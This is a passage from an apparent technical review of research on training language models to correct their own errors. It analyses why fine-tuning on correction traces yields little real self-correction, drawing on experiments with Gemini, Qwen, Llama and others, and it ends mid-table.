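The decline on self-generated first attempts is also hard to reconcile with the final test results. Gemini repaired 11.3% of its wrong answers after Pair-SFT, compared with 9.7% before any fine-tuning, and its accuracy after revision also rose. The decline may start from a peak early in training, or it may occur on different problems. In either case, the curves are evidence of a growing difference between old and new first attempts, not evidence that Pair-SFT left Gemini worse at self-correction than before.

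### Repairing another model's programs

Kumar and colleagues also compared the two sources of errors on programming tasks. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on two benchmarks. MBPP-R contains faulty programs to repair. HumanEval has 164 problems, for which the model wrote programs and then revised them. The counts in brackets are again the published percentages converted to numbers of problems.

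| Model | Repaired on MBPP-R | HumanEval, right at first attempt | Right at revision | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.3% | 53.7% (88) | 56.7% (93) | 7.9% (13) | 4.9% (8) |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% (92) | 54.3% (89) | 4.3% (7) | 6.1% (10) |

Pair-SFT raised the repair rate on other models' programs by 12.5 points. On HumanEval, however, the self-correction gain fell from +3.0 points to −1.8. The model repaired 13 of its 76 wrong programs (17%) before fine-tuning and 7 of 72 (10%) afterwards.

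In the HumanEval half of this contrast, the two gains differ by only eight problems out of 164. Neither gain is distinguishable from zero by the sign test used for the MATH results (p = 0.38 before fine-tuning and 0.63 after). The fall in the repair rate from 17% to 10% could easily be chance as well.

MBPP-R is larger, but its programs are less varied than their number suggests. In *NExT*, Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) built it from failed solutions that language models had written for an earlier paper, keeping at most 20 per problem. The evaluation set has 1,468 faulty programs for only 90 problems, or about 16 per problem. A model that learns to solve one of these problems can get credit for fixing every faulty program written for it.

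MBPP-R and HumanEval also differ in ways other than the source of the errors. Every first attempt in MBPP-R is wrong, so a model loses nothing by always rewriting the program. On HumanEval, more than half of the first attempts were right. Ni and colleagues show the model the test cases used for grading, while Kumar and colleagues note that HumanEval's tests are hidden from the model. MBPP-R also uses the same kind of problem as the training data. Kumar and colleagues describe that data only as MBPP, so it may have included some of the 90 problems.

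A model could therefore do better on MBPP-R and no better on HumanEval without any shift in the errors. The comparison does show that how well a model repairs other models' programs is a poor predictor of how well it corrects its own. SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model on its own current attempts, repaired 60.6% of the programs in MBPP-R, almost the same as Pair-SFT. But on HumanEval its self-correction gain was 12.2 points, 14 points higher than Pair-SFT's.

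### Errors planted in arithmetic and Sudoku

If self-correction training fails because the traces contain the wrong errors, one remedy would be to plant errors that closely resemble the model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three open models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. They borrowed the idea from self-driving, where developers shift the camera's position during training and teach the car to steer back into its lane.

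The models had to multiply four-digit numbers or solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. They corrected individual steps within a single answer, not in a separate revision. Wu and colleagues left 80% of the training solutions untouched and planted one to four errors at random steps in the rest. In one example, they replaced the correct step, 9872 + 86380 = 96252, with three steps: the same sum with the wrong result 106252, the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct step. They masked only the wrong step, so the model learned to write the admission and the correction but not the error.

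To choose realistic errors, the researchers first fine-tuned models on clean solutions and looked at the mistakes those models made. For multiplication, they then chose six types of error to plant, such as missing or extra carries and single wrong digits. To check how well these matched real errors, they took 100 wrong steps by a model fine-tuned on clean solutions, generated 10,000 planted errors for the same step in each case, and looked for an exact match. They found at least one for 95.3% of Qwen's errors, 96.0% of Llama's and 99.0% of Gemma's.

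In the main test, Wu and colleagues cut off a solution right after its first error and had the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model admitted it next, and as corrected if the model then gave the right step. Some of the errors were planted. The others came from a second model, trained from the same base model but only on clean solutions, so they were similar to the tested model's own errors, though it had not made them itself.

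| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Sister model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |

The models learned to correct planted errors but lost much of that ability when the errors came from a model like themselves, so their final answers improved little. Training on planted errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than five points over training on clean solutions. In Sudoku, it added about ten points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma. Qwen repaired at most 8% of errors, which would add less than eight points even if every solution had contained one, so some of its Sudoku improvement probably came from making fewer errors to begin with.

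### Why realistic errors were not enough

Part of the answer is that coverage is a weak requirement. An error that the planting procedure produces only three times in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 tries, and so counting as covered, but the model might almost never see it in training. Two distributions can cover the same errors and still have a total variation distance close to 1 in the bound above.

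For Qwen, however, the frequencies also matched fairly well. In 70% of its incorrect solutions, the planting procedure gave the exact error a probability above 15%. The correction rate still fell from 99% to 40%.

The remaining difference may lie in where the errors occur. Wu and colleagues measured coverage as how often planting an error at a step the model had got wrong would give the same wrong result. But in the training data they planted errors at random steps, most of which the model could calculate correctly. At those steps, the model can find the error by redoing the calculation and comparing the results. This is less likely to work on the model's own errors, because it will probably get the same wrong result again. A planted error can therefore be much easier to correct than a real one, even when the two are identical.

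This would also explain why the method works better for cars. A car's sensors can usually still detect the lane after the car drifts towards its edge, whatever caused the drift, but a model that has made an arithmetic error often has to rely on the same faulty calculation to detect it.

The models' behaviour after admitting an error fits this explanation. Wu and colleagues report that when a model recognised an error but failed to correct it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again. The rate appears lower in their figures for Qwen in multiplication. Out of 100 errors, Qwen recognised 78 and corrected 40, leaving 38 recognised but uncorrected. It repeated the original error in 25% of its 60 failures, so in at most 15 of those 38 cases (about 40%). Even at this lower rate, the model often repeated a mistake it had admitted. Sampling with more randomness generally did not change the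 correction rates significantly, so greedy decoding is not the main cause.

A model can thus learn to announce a mistake without learning to fix it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different setting. Researchers pushed Llama-3.1-8B off topic by altering its internal activations, and fine-tuned it on examples of recovery with the off-topic text masked. With more of these examples in the training data, the model stopped and tried again more often, but the share of retries that improved the answer stayed about the same. The researchers had adjusted the disturbance for each model to make the first attempts equally difficult, so harder first attempts can't explain the lack of improvement.

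Wu and colleagues considered another explanation, the solver-verifier gap, which is the difference in difficulty between producing a step and checking it. In multiplication, checking a step is about as hard as producing it, so a model may have no easier way to find its mistakes. They chose Sudoku because a move that repeats a number within a row is easy to spot. Yet Qwen's recognition rate fell from 94% to 8% in Sudoku, a larger drop than in multiplication, so the difficulty of checking can't be the only problem. It may still matter, since planted errors improved accuracy more in Sudoku than in multiplication for two of the three models.

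The Sudoku result is less decisive than it looks. Wu and colleagues allowed moves only in cells where one number was still possible. Half of the planted errors were invalid moves, such as repeating a number in a row, and the other half were moves into cells that still had several options. To spot the second kind, the model has to work out which numbers were possible, which is close to solving the step. Wu and colleagues also report exact-match coverage only for multiplication. Recognition therefore fell most on the task where the match between planted and real errors is least certain.

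### The same error under a different name

A model might also treat an error differently just because it appears in the model's own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same error in either the user's message or the model's answer. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's answer. At that average, a model that reached the right answer 60% of the time when the error was in the user's message would reach it only about 21% of the time when the error was in its own answer. The models were not told to revise, so some may simply have continued from the error.

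Changing the apparent author helped a great deal with planted errors, which models usually know how to fix, but much less with errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This difference agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that a model's real errors tend to occur where it lacks a better answer. Tsui cautions that some of the remaining failures could have causes other than missing knowledge.

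In the Gemini test, both sets of first attempts presumably appeared in the same place in the conversation, as the model's own answers. If so, the difference between the two sets can't be due to who appeared to have written them.

### Frozen and evolving first attempts

Researchers can also study the shift by controlling it during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran STaR on revisions in two versions. In the frozen version, the original model writes the first attempts in every round, and the newest model learns to revise them. In the evolving version, the newest model writes both the first attempts and the revisions. The frozen version has no shift in first attempts as long as the original model also writes them at test time, as it did in the researchers' evaluation. The evolving version still has a small shift, because each round trains on first attempts from the previous round's model.

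They tested both on 500 factual questions, with two filters and two starting points for fine-tuning. In the table, the "improved" filter kept only traces whose revision scored higher than the first attempt, and "+ correct" also kept correct-to-correct traces. Each cell gives the best accuracy of the first attempt and of the revision, in per cent.

| Model | Filter | Each round starts from | Frozen first attempts | Evolving first attempts |
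|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini | Improved | Original model | 29.4 → 35.4 | 35.2 → 38.4 |
| Phi3-mini | Improved | Newest model | 29.4 → 37.4 | 39.2 → 39.4 |
| Phi3-mini | + correct | Original model | 29.4 → 34.8 | 31.6 → 35.6 |
| Phi3-mini | + correct | Newest model | 29.4 → 37.4 | 29.4 → 35.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Improved | Original model | 21.2 → 20.8 | 24.4 → 23.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Improved | Newest model | 21.2 → 21.2 | 23.6 → 23.0 |
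| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | + correct | Original model | 21.2 → 19.8 | 24.0 → 22.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | + correct | Newest model | 21.2 → 20.6 | 23.4 → 22.8 |

For Phi3-mini, revisions scored 5.4 to 8.0 points higher than first attempts in the frozen version and 0.2 to 6.2 points higher in the evolving one. The gain was smaller in the evolving version in all four settings, mostly because first attempts improved, but the evolving version's final answers were still better in three of the four. Revision did not help Qwen in either version.

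These differences are not strictly self-correction gains, because each number is the highest score over all rounds, measured on the test questions, and the best first attempts and best revisions may come from different rounds. Choosing the best round also favours the frozen version, because its first-attempt score never changes and only its revisions can benefit from a lucky round. Each setting had a single run, and with 500 questions the standard error of an accuracy near 37% is about two points. Another table in the paper lists Qwen's best first-attempt accuracy as 30.0%, compared with 24.4% here, for what appears to be the same configuration.

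Even taken at face value, the frozen results may owe little to correction. In the evolving version, Phi3-mini reached 39.2% on its first attempts, higher than any score after revision in the frozen version. A reviser that had improved as much could have gained eight points over the frozen first attempts by ignoring them and answering the question again. Moskvoretskii and colleagues do not report how well the revisers from the frozen version answer from scratch, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from correction.

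The evolving version shows how quickly a fixed set of traces can go out of date. The accuracy of the first attempts rose in seven of the eight evolving settings, even though they were masked. The frozen version avoids this only by keeping the original model to write the first attempts. This requires two models, a generator and a separate corrector, as in Welleck and colleagues' work, and gives up the aim of having one model correct itself.

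## Why copying the first answer fits the training data

Gemini changed its answers less often after Pair-SFT, although every revision in the training traces differs from its first attempt. Kumar and colleagues argue for one cause of the collapse but don't prove it. Other explanations come from neighbouring fields or follow from the form of the loss. They predict copying in different models, so the results already described can test them.

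### Most of a small correction is copied text

Suppose a revision has 200 tokens, of which 190 repeat the first attempt and 10 are new. The table gives the SFT loss for three hypothetical models. The first writes the solution from scratch, giving each repeated token a probability of 0.7 and each new one 0.2. The second has learned to copy, and gives each repeated token 0.99 and each new one 0.1. The third also copies, but gives each new token 0.9.

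| Model | Loss on 190 repeated tokens | Loss on 10 new tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes afresh | 67.8 | 16.1 | 83.9 |
| Copies | 1.9 | 23.0 | 24.9 |
| Copies and corrects | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Copying the first answer alone removes 70% of the loss, even though it makes the correction less likely. Copying is also easy to learn, because the first answer is in the input.

Training should not stop at copying, however, because once the model copies well, 92% of the remaining loss comes from the ten new tokens, and the gradient is concentrated on them too. So overlap explains why a model learns to copy first, but the model keeps copying only if it can't learn to predict the changes or if training ends too soon. Greedy decoding makes the problem worse, because a model that gives the corrected token a probability of 0.4 and the original token 0.6 will still copy the error, even though it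 has learned a good deal about the correction.

Researchers in grammar correction described this problem years before Kumar and colleagues' paper, which does not give this explanation. *CUNI System for the Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* (2019) warns that a system trained on text with few errors may settle on copying its input unchanged. It adopts a remedy from *Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task* (Junczys-Dowmunt, Guha and colleagues, 2018). In one of the training sets used in that 2018 paper, essays by learners of English, only 6% of the tokens contained errors. The paper's basic system made few corrections, and although about two-thirds of them were right, it found only 10% to 12% of the errors.

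They then multiplied the loss on every changed token by three. In an improved version of the system, this raised the share of errors corrected from 20.8% to 28.8% but lowered the share of its corrections that were right from 67.5% to 59.8%. Overlap was therefore part of the reason for the missing edits. But the system still missed about seven errors in ten, and increasing the weight to five raised the share corrected only to 30.8%.

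The evidence from program repair is more mixed. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs. As with Gemini, ordinary SFT taught the model to make smaller edits without making it much better at repair. On a benchmark of real Java bugs, the average edit shrank from 142.9 to 93.5 characters, while the share of attempts that passed the tests rose only from 5.8% to 6.1%.

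In the same experiments, extra weight on the copied tokens should have made repair worse if overlap alone caused the problem, but doubling that weight raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1%, and quadrupling it brought the rate back to 8.2%. Removing the copied tokens from the loss made the model copy more, raising the share of lines it preserved from 68.3% to 75.8%. These models were given a program with a known bug, and their usual fault was to rewrite too much. The edit sizes also cover only patches that passed the tests, so they leave out any exact copies of the faulty program.

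For Gemini, overlap between the first and second answers best explains the STaR+ results, because the training traces and the trained model's revisions both contained mostly small edits. It explains the Pair-SFT results poorly, because two separately written solutions might match on only 80 of 200 tokens. With the same invented probabilities, copying would lower the loss by about 28 units on those 80 tokens and raise it by about 83 on the other 120. Copying therefore raises the total loss on Pair-SFT traces, so something else must cause the model to leave its answers mostly unchanged.

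### The copycat problem in imitation learning

Programs that learn to drive from recorded journeys can similarly learn to repeat their previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. At every moment but one, the driver does what they did the moment before. A program that always repeats the previous action therefore makes only one mistake on the recording, but on the road it stays stopped after the light turns green.

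Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem when successive actions are strongly correlated and the program can easily recover past actions from its input. A small correction meets both conditions. The first attempt corresponds to the past actions, and the first changed token to the green light.

They measured the habit by training programs to control simulated bodies and testing how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the trained program was more predictable than the expert it imitated. With a simulated humanoid, the mean squared prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the program. Some simulated cheetahs never moved from their resting position.

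Testing on held-out data, the usual check for overfitting, does not catch this. Earlier work found that when programs trained to imitate experts see past observations as well as the current one, they often predict held-out expert actions better but perform worse when they act.

Researchers in the two fields have also tried similar fixes. One is to put more weight on moments of change. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a method that gives extra weight to such moments in the recordings, much as Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues did with changed words. Another is to hide some of what the program could copy. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system trained without its record of past positions in half of the examples. In grammar correction, blanking out a fifth of the input words raised the share of errors corrected from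 9.5% to 15.5%.

The analogy has an important limit. The green light is visible to the driving program, which fails because it relies on something else, but a language model may have no equally clear sign that its answer is wrong. In the error-injection experiments, models often repeated a wrong step right after writing that it was wrong, so giving the correction more weight would not necessarily have led them to the right step.

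### When the model cannot tell right from wrong

A model that gets no usable sign of its errors can still learn how often the traces keep an answer. The following argument is a reconstruction from standard properties of the loss. Let q be the share of traces that keep the answer of the first attempt, and let k be the probability with which the model keeps it. If right and wrong first attempts look alike to the model, k has to be the same for both, and the average loss on this choice is

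$$\ell(k)=-q\log k-(1-q)\log(1-k).$$

The loss is lowest at k = q, the only point where its derivative is zero. With q = 0.6, the model minimizes the loss when it assigns a 60% probability to keeping its answer. If it samples its revisions, it changes 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, so the model keeps every answer whenever q is above one half.

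The mathematics is certain, but its application to language models is a conjecture. It treats a whole revision as a single choice, and real models usually have some evidence of their errors. Suppose the model observes a sign s, such as low confidence in one step. Greedy decoding then changes the answer only if

$$\frac{P(s\mid \text{wrong})}{P(s\mid \text{right})}>\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The sign has to be more than 1.5 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones when q = 0.6, and more than nine times as common when q = 0.9. With more correct-to-correct traces, the model therefore needs stronger evidence before it changes an answer, which protects right answers but leaves more wrong ones in place.

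Yang and colleagues saw both effects in BoolQ experiments on Llama2-7B as the share of correct-to-correct traces rose. The model trained on both kinds of trace also treated right and wrong answers differently, so it could tell them apart to some degree.

Grammar correction offers similar evidence. When Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues removed correct sentences from the essay data until 15% of the tokens contained errors, the share of errors their system corrected rose from 17.3% to 20.8%, and its corrections were no less accurate.

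Kumar and colleagues do not give the actual mixture of traces for STaR+, but we can roughly estimate q. Before training, 184 of Gemini's answers to the 500 test problems stayed right and 23 went from wrong to right. If Gemini did about as well on the training problems, and if Kumar and colleagues kept every trace that ended in a right answer, there were about eight correct-to-correct traces for each correction, and q was about 0.89. Gemini would then have needed strong evidence to change an answer, which is consistent with how few changes it made after training.

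This explanation doesn't hold for traces without correct-to-correct examples. In that case q is zero, so the model should always change its answer. Llama2-7B did almost exactly that on BoolQ after training only on wrong-to-right traces, but 244 of Gemini's 262 right answers stayed right after Pair-SFT. A model that has learned to change its answer can give the other one on a yes-or-no question, but it still has to find a new answer on a competition problem.

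Code-editing models also copy their input, even when every training example contains a change. *CoditT5* (2022) tested several small models on fixing bugs, updating comments and carrying out reviewers' requests, which all require an edit. Two ordinary models fine-tuned on these tasks returned the input unchanged in 6% to 34% of test cases. The CoditT5 model, which was pretrained to edit and writes a plan of its edits before the new text, did so in 0.6% to 5.7%.

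However, less copying led to few additional correct edits. On the full comment-updating test, copying fell from 25.5% with CodeT5, one of the ordinary models, to 5.7% with CoditT5, but the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference rose only from 28.6% to 29.4%. Although exact matching misses good edits that use different wording, these results suggest that most of the copies were replaced by outputs that did not match the reference.

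### Revisions that do not depend on the first attempt

Pair-SFT traces have another property that could make a model cautious. If the researchers pair right and wrong answers to a problem at random, the choice of first attempt has no influence on the choice of revision. In symbols,

$$p(y_2\mid x,y_1)=p(y_2\mid x).$$

When incorrect and correct answers are paired at random, the loss is lowest for a model that ignores the first attempt and writes a correct answer from the problem alone. Kumar and colleagues do not say how they matched the answers, but they describe the traces as synthetic pairs of incorrect and correct responses. By contrast, Welleck and colleagues' method can favour corrections that stay close to the draft, so in those pairs the draft helps to predict the revision.

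A model that ignores its first attempt can appear to copy it, because under greedy decoding it will often solve the problem the same way again. This would explain why Pair-SFT led the model to spoil far fewer correct answers but fix barely any more wrong ones, and why further attempts brought no improvement.

Replacing a model's first attempt with another model's can show whether it copies the attempt or solves the problem again, because a model that only copies would repeat every mistake. After Pair-SFT, Gemini repaired 59.8% of other models' faulty programs, which suggests it was solving the problems again. Pair-SFT may therefore not teach copying at all, and the edits may be small because the model's two attempts at the same problem are similar.

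Adding correct-to-correct traces makes the first attempt more useful for predicting the final answer. In wrong-to-right traces, the first answer only rules out one possibility. When some first attempts are right, the first answer is also a candidate for the final one, which is especially useful on problems the model can't solve. If most first attempts are right, repeating the first answer is a good guess. This could explain why Pair-SFT+ went from few changes between right and wrong to none. Swapping the first attempts could test this conjecture.

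### Two strategies with the same score

Kumar and colleagues begin their explanation with two ways a model can get the same score on its training problems. It can learn to improve its first attempt, or it can learn to give the best possible first attempt and leave it unchanged. Suppose there are 100 training problems. One model gets 60 right at the first attempt and fixes the other 40, while a second gets all 100 right at the first attempt and changes nothing. They get the same score if only the final answer counts. If the first attempt counted too, the second model would score higher.

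The difference matters on new problems, because the second model may have memorised the training answers and have no way to improve a wrong first attempt. A large model has enough parameters to learn either strategy, and Kumar and colleagues argue that it will not reliably learn to correct itself unless training makes answering directly less attractive.

This argument was made about reinforcement learning, after plain reinforcement learning had also collapsed, and it needs some adjustment for SFT. In a wrong-to-right trace, the first attempt is fixed and wrong, so copying it would give a high loss even if the model could now solve the problem at once. The model could instead avoid learning to correct by ignoring the attempt and writing out a memorised solution, as with random pairing. The argument therefore better explains why SFT may fail to teach correction than why the model copies its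 first answer exactly.

Kumar and colleagues support this by citing *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019). In meta-learning, a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Yin and colleagues describe a model that must tell how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. Each task covers one object and includes example pictures that reveal its standard position. If there are only a few training objects, the model can memorise all their standard positions and ignore the examples. It then does well on new pictures of those objects but fails on objects it wasn't trained on.

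Yin and colleagues call this complete memorisation and define it by the condition

$$I(\hat{y}^{*};\mathcal{D}\mid x^{*},\theta)=0.$$

Here x* is the new input, ŷ* the model's prediction, D the task's examples and θ the parameters learned across tasks. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. A value of zero means that, for a given input and parameters, the examples don't affect the prediction. In self-correction, the first attempt takes the place of D.

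Memorisation is possible when one model can solve all the training tasks without looking at the examples. Yin and colleagues call such tasks non-mutually-exclusive. (Kumar and colleagues write "mutually exclusive", which reverses the condition.) In image classification, researchers can prevent memorisation by shuffling the labels, so that a cat is class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next. The model then has to read the examples to learn which label to use. This doesn't work in mathematics, because the right answer to a problem stays the same.

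The comparison is also weak because no model can know the standard position of an unfamiliar object without examples, whereas a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it. A first attempt can save work, but a perfect solver would not need any information from it. Ignoring the attempt is therefore a mistake only for a model that could do better by building on it.

The failure may also start on the training problems, before the model has to generalise. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) measured corrections on those problems. On science questions, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct turned about 29% of its wrong answers into right ones at the next step, and a supervised baseline did no better. The paper's own training method corrected about 51%.

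### One decision among hundreds of tokens

Another theory separates the decision to revise from the ability to find a better answer. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that samples an answer, decides whether to stop or try again, and repeats until it stops. The same network samples the answers and makes the decisions, and phrases such as "Let me recompute" mark the decisions to try again.

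Let s be the probability that a sampled answer is right, c the probability of stopping after a right answer, and w the probability of trying again after a wrong one. In each round, the model stops with a right answer with probability sc. It tries again with probability s(1 − c) + (1 − s)w. Adding up all possible rounds gives Zhao and colleagues' formula for final accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{sc}{1-\big[s(1-c)+(1-s)w\big]}.$$

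Suppose a model samples a right answer 40% of the time and always stops when it does, so s = 0.4 and c = 1. If it retries after half of its wrong answers, w is 0.5 and its accuracy is 0.4/0.7, or 57%. If it never retries, w is 0 and its accuracy stays at 40%.

The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success as the first sample. This is optimistic because a model often repeats its own mistakes. If every retry after a wrong answer reproduced the same error, raising w would not help.

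Other evidence supports the distinction between deciding and sampling. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic. Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed raised the share of responses in which it started again from 7.4% to 31.7%. About half of these responses ended with an improved answer, with or without the instruction.

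Zhao and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, in either order. They trained one version with SFT on 20,000 solutions, some of which contained errors and corrections, and another with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows each version's accuracy, in per cent, on 100 problems of each size, where 3×6 means a three-digit number times a six-digit one.

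| Model | 3×3 | 3×4 | 3×5 | 3×6 | 3×7 | 3×8 | 3×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SFT with corrections | 96 | 92 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 53 | 34 |

The SFT model and the model trained with reinforcement learning did equally well up to 3×5, and then the SFT model fell far behind. It had learned to correct errors in traces, but on the harder, unfamiliar problems its probability of retrying after a wrong answer dropped towards zero. The model trained with reinforcement learning still retried after 40% to 60% of its wrong answers. Both models usually stopped when they were right.

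By Zhao and colleagues' own formula, better first answers account for most of the 68-point accuracy gap on 3×7 between the SFT model (4%) and the model trained with reinforcement learning (72%). They conclude instead that reinforcement learning generalises better mainly because it makes better decisions. The SFT model almost never retried, so its first answers were also right only about 4% of the time. A retry probability of 0.5 would have raised its accuracy to just 8%. The model trained with reinforcement learning had retry probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, which implies that about 51% to 61% of its first answers were right, if it always stopped after a right one.

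The same is true on 3×6, where the SFT model would have reached at most about 66% with a retry probability of 0.5, still far below 90%. These estimates are rough because Zhao and colleagues estimated the probabilities without the answers that reached the length limit. Even so, the loss of retries looks like a real effect of SFT, but it seems to explain only a small part of the difference in accuracy.

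Zhao and colleagues begin their explanation of why SFT does not train the decision with a penalty used in reinforcement learning. The penalty keeps the model close to a frozen earlier version, and is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It adds up a term for every token. Zhao and colleagues count a decision as one token, while an answer may have hundreds, so the penalty mostly limits changes to the answers. They explain the success of reinforcement learning by the decision staying relatively free to follow the reward.

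They then write that SFT "operates similarly to a KL-divergence" between the model and its training data. Minimising the SFT loss does minimise a KL divergence, but it moves the model towards the traces, including the decisions in them, whereas the penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches both the answers and the decisions, however few tokens the decisions take up. The theorem about the penalty therefore does not show that SFT must neglect the decisions.

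An appendix offers a separate argument for SFT. It assigns each token a reward of one divided by the token's probability, then adds up the rewards of all later tokens. But the appendix's formula for the SFT gradient gives every token's log-probability a weight of one and contains no such sum. Because the text of a trace is fixed, later tokens do not change the weight on an earlier decision.

Length alone may still leave the decision whether to revise poorly trained. Suppose the 200 tokens of a revision have an average loss of 0.1 each, or 20 in total, and one further token determines whether to revise. A model that gives the correct choice a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. Predicting that choice perfectly would lower the total loss by only about 3%, so training could end with a low loss and a poor decision. However, the gradient is larger for tokens the model predicts badly, so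 a decision it keeps getting wrong still gets a strong training signal. Whether length alone is enough to cause the problem is an open question.

The multiplication experiment can't show why the SFT model stopped retrying, because SFT and reinforcement learning differed in more than their loss. SFT used a fixed set of solutions, while reinforcement learning trained the model on its own current answers and scored whether they were right. The SFT model may have stopped because decisions about whether to retry take up few tokens, or because its new mistakes did not resemble the ones in its training traces.

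## What happens when the traces contain more corrections

Fine-tuning on correction traces often leaves a model that corrects very little. One possible remedy is richer data, with longer traces, a larger share of corrections or more consistent ones. To judge these remedies, it helps to split the repair rate r into two factors:

$$r = v \times h$$

v is the share of wrong first answers that the model changes, and h is the share of those changes that give the right answer. A model that copies all its first answers has v = 0. If training raises v from 10% to 50% while h stays at 20%, the model corrects 10% of its wrong first answers, up from 2%.

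### How often reasoning models change their answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through their long reasoning, then check it and carry on before giving a final answer, so their reasoning contains many possible revisions. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. They had a language model mark each line that stated a candidate answer and called the text between one candidate and the next a reflection.

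More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over the five benchmarks, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first candidate answers. Mistral's Magistral-Small wrote about 6,500 of its 15,900 tokens after its first candidate answer and gained 3.0 points.

The 90% figure understates how useful reflection is. The models' first candidates were right 61.5% to 89.1% of the time, and a right answer should stay as it is. The models also restated their answers most often on easy problems, and each repeat of a right answer counts as a confirmation. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 candidates per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but only 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025.

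Looking only at wrong first candidates is more informative. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% at the first candidate to 97.4% at the end, so reflection repaired at least 5.2 of the 7.8 points of error, or two-thirds. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%, so reflection repaired a net 2% or so of the errors.

The MATH500 figure is probably too high. Human annotators rejected about 6% of the marked candidates, and if the marking model marks an intermediate result as an answer, the real answer that follows looks like a correction. Kang and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate. This lowered the MATH500 score by 3.0 points, less than the 5.2 estimated from the marked candidates. Across all five benchmarks, it lowered the score by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection appeared to add.

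Neither method counts mistakes that a model catches before it states its first candidate. A reasoning model may do much of its self-correction there.

### Longer traces improve the first answer

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces with different amounts of reflection to find out what reflection teaches. They started with reasoning by Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, at its second, and so on up to its sixth. After each cut, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and had Qwen3-8B write the final answer.

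Each of the six training sets had 28 million tokens. Longer traces use more tokens per problem, so the set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 problems, while the set cut at the sixth covered only 3,405.

Training on the longest traces gave better models, even with half as many problems. Averaged over the two models, accuracy was 4.05 points higher with traces cut at the sixth candidate than with traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy improved by 3.8 points, with 2.65 from first answers and 1.15 (about 30%) from reflection.

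This experiment varied the amount of checking more than the number of corrections. Kang and colleagues describe every trace as solving its problem correctly, wherever they cut it, which implies that every candidate answer was right, including the first. Models trained on longer traces saw more confirmations of right answers but had little chance to learn to fix wrong ones.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflection shows a model several ways to solve the same problem. That would explain how training on text that comes after an answer can improve the answer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues saw a similar effect with two-attempt traces, where training only on the revisions made Phi3-mini's first attempts more accurate.

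### A larger share of corrective traces

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of corrections more directly in a second experiment. For about 6,000 problems, they collected two traces by Qwen3-8B, one with at least one change from a wrong candidate to a right one and the other with only right candidates. They built five training sets from the same problems, using the corrective trace for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. In the table, "corrected next" is the probability that a wrong candidate is followed by a right one.

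| Problems with a corrective trace | Llama: corrected next | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: corrected next | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
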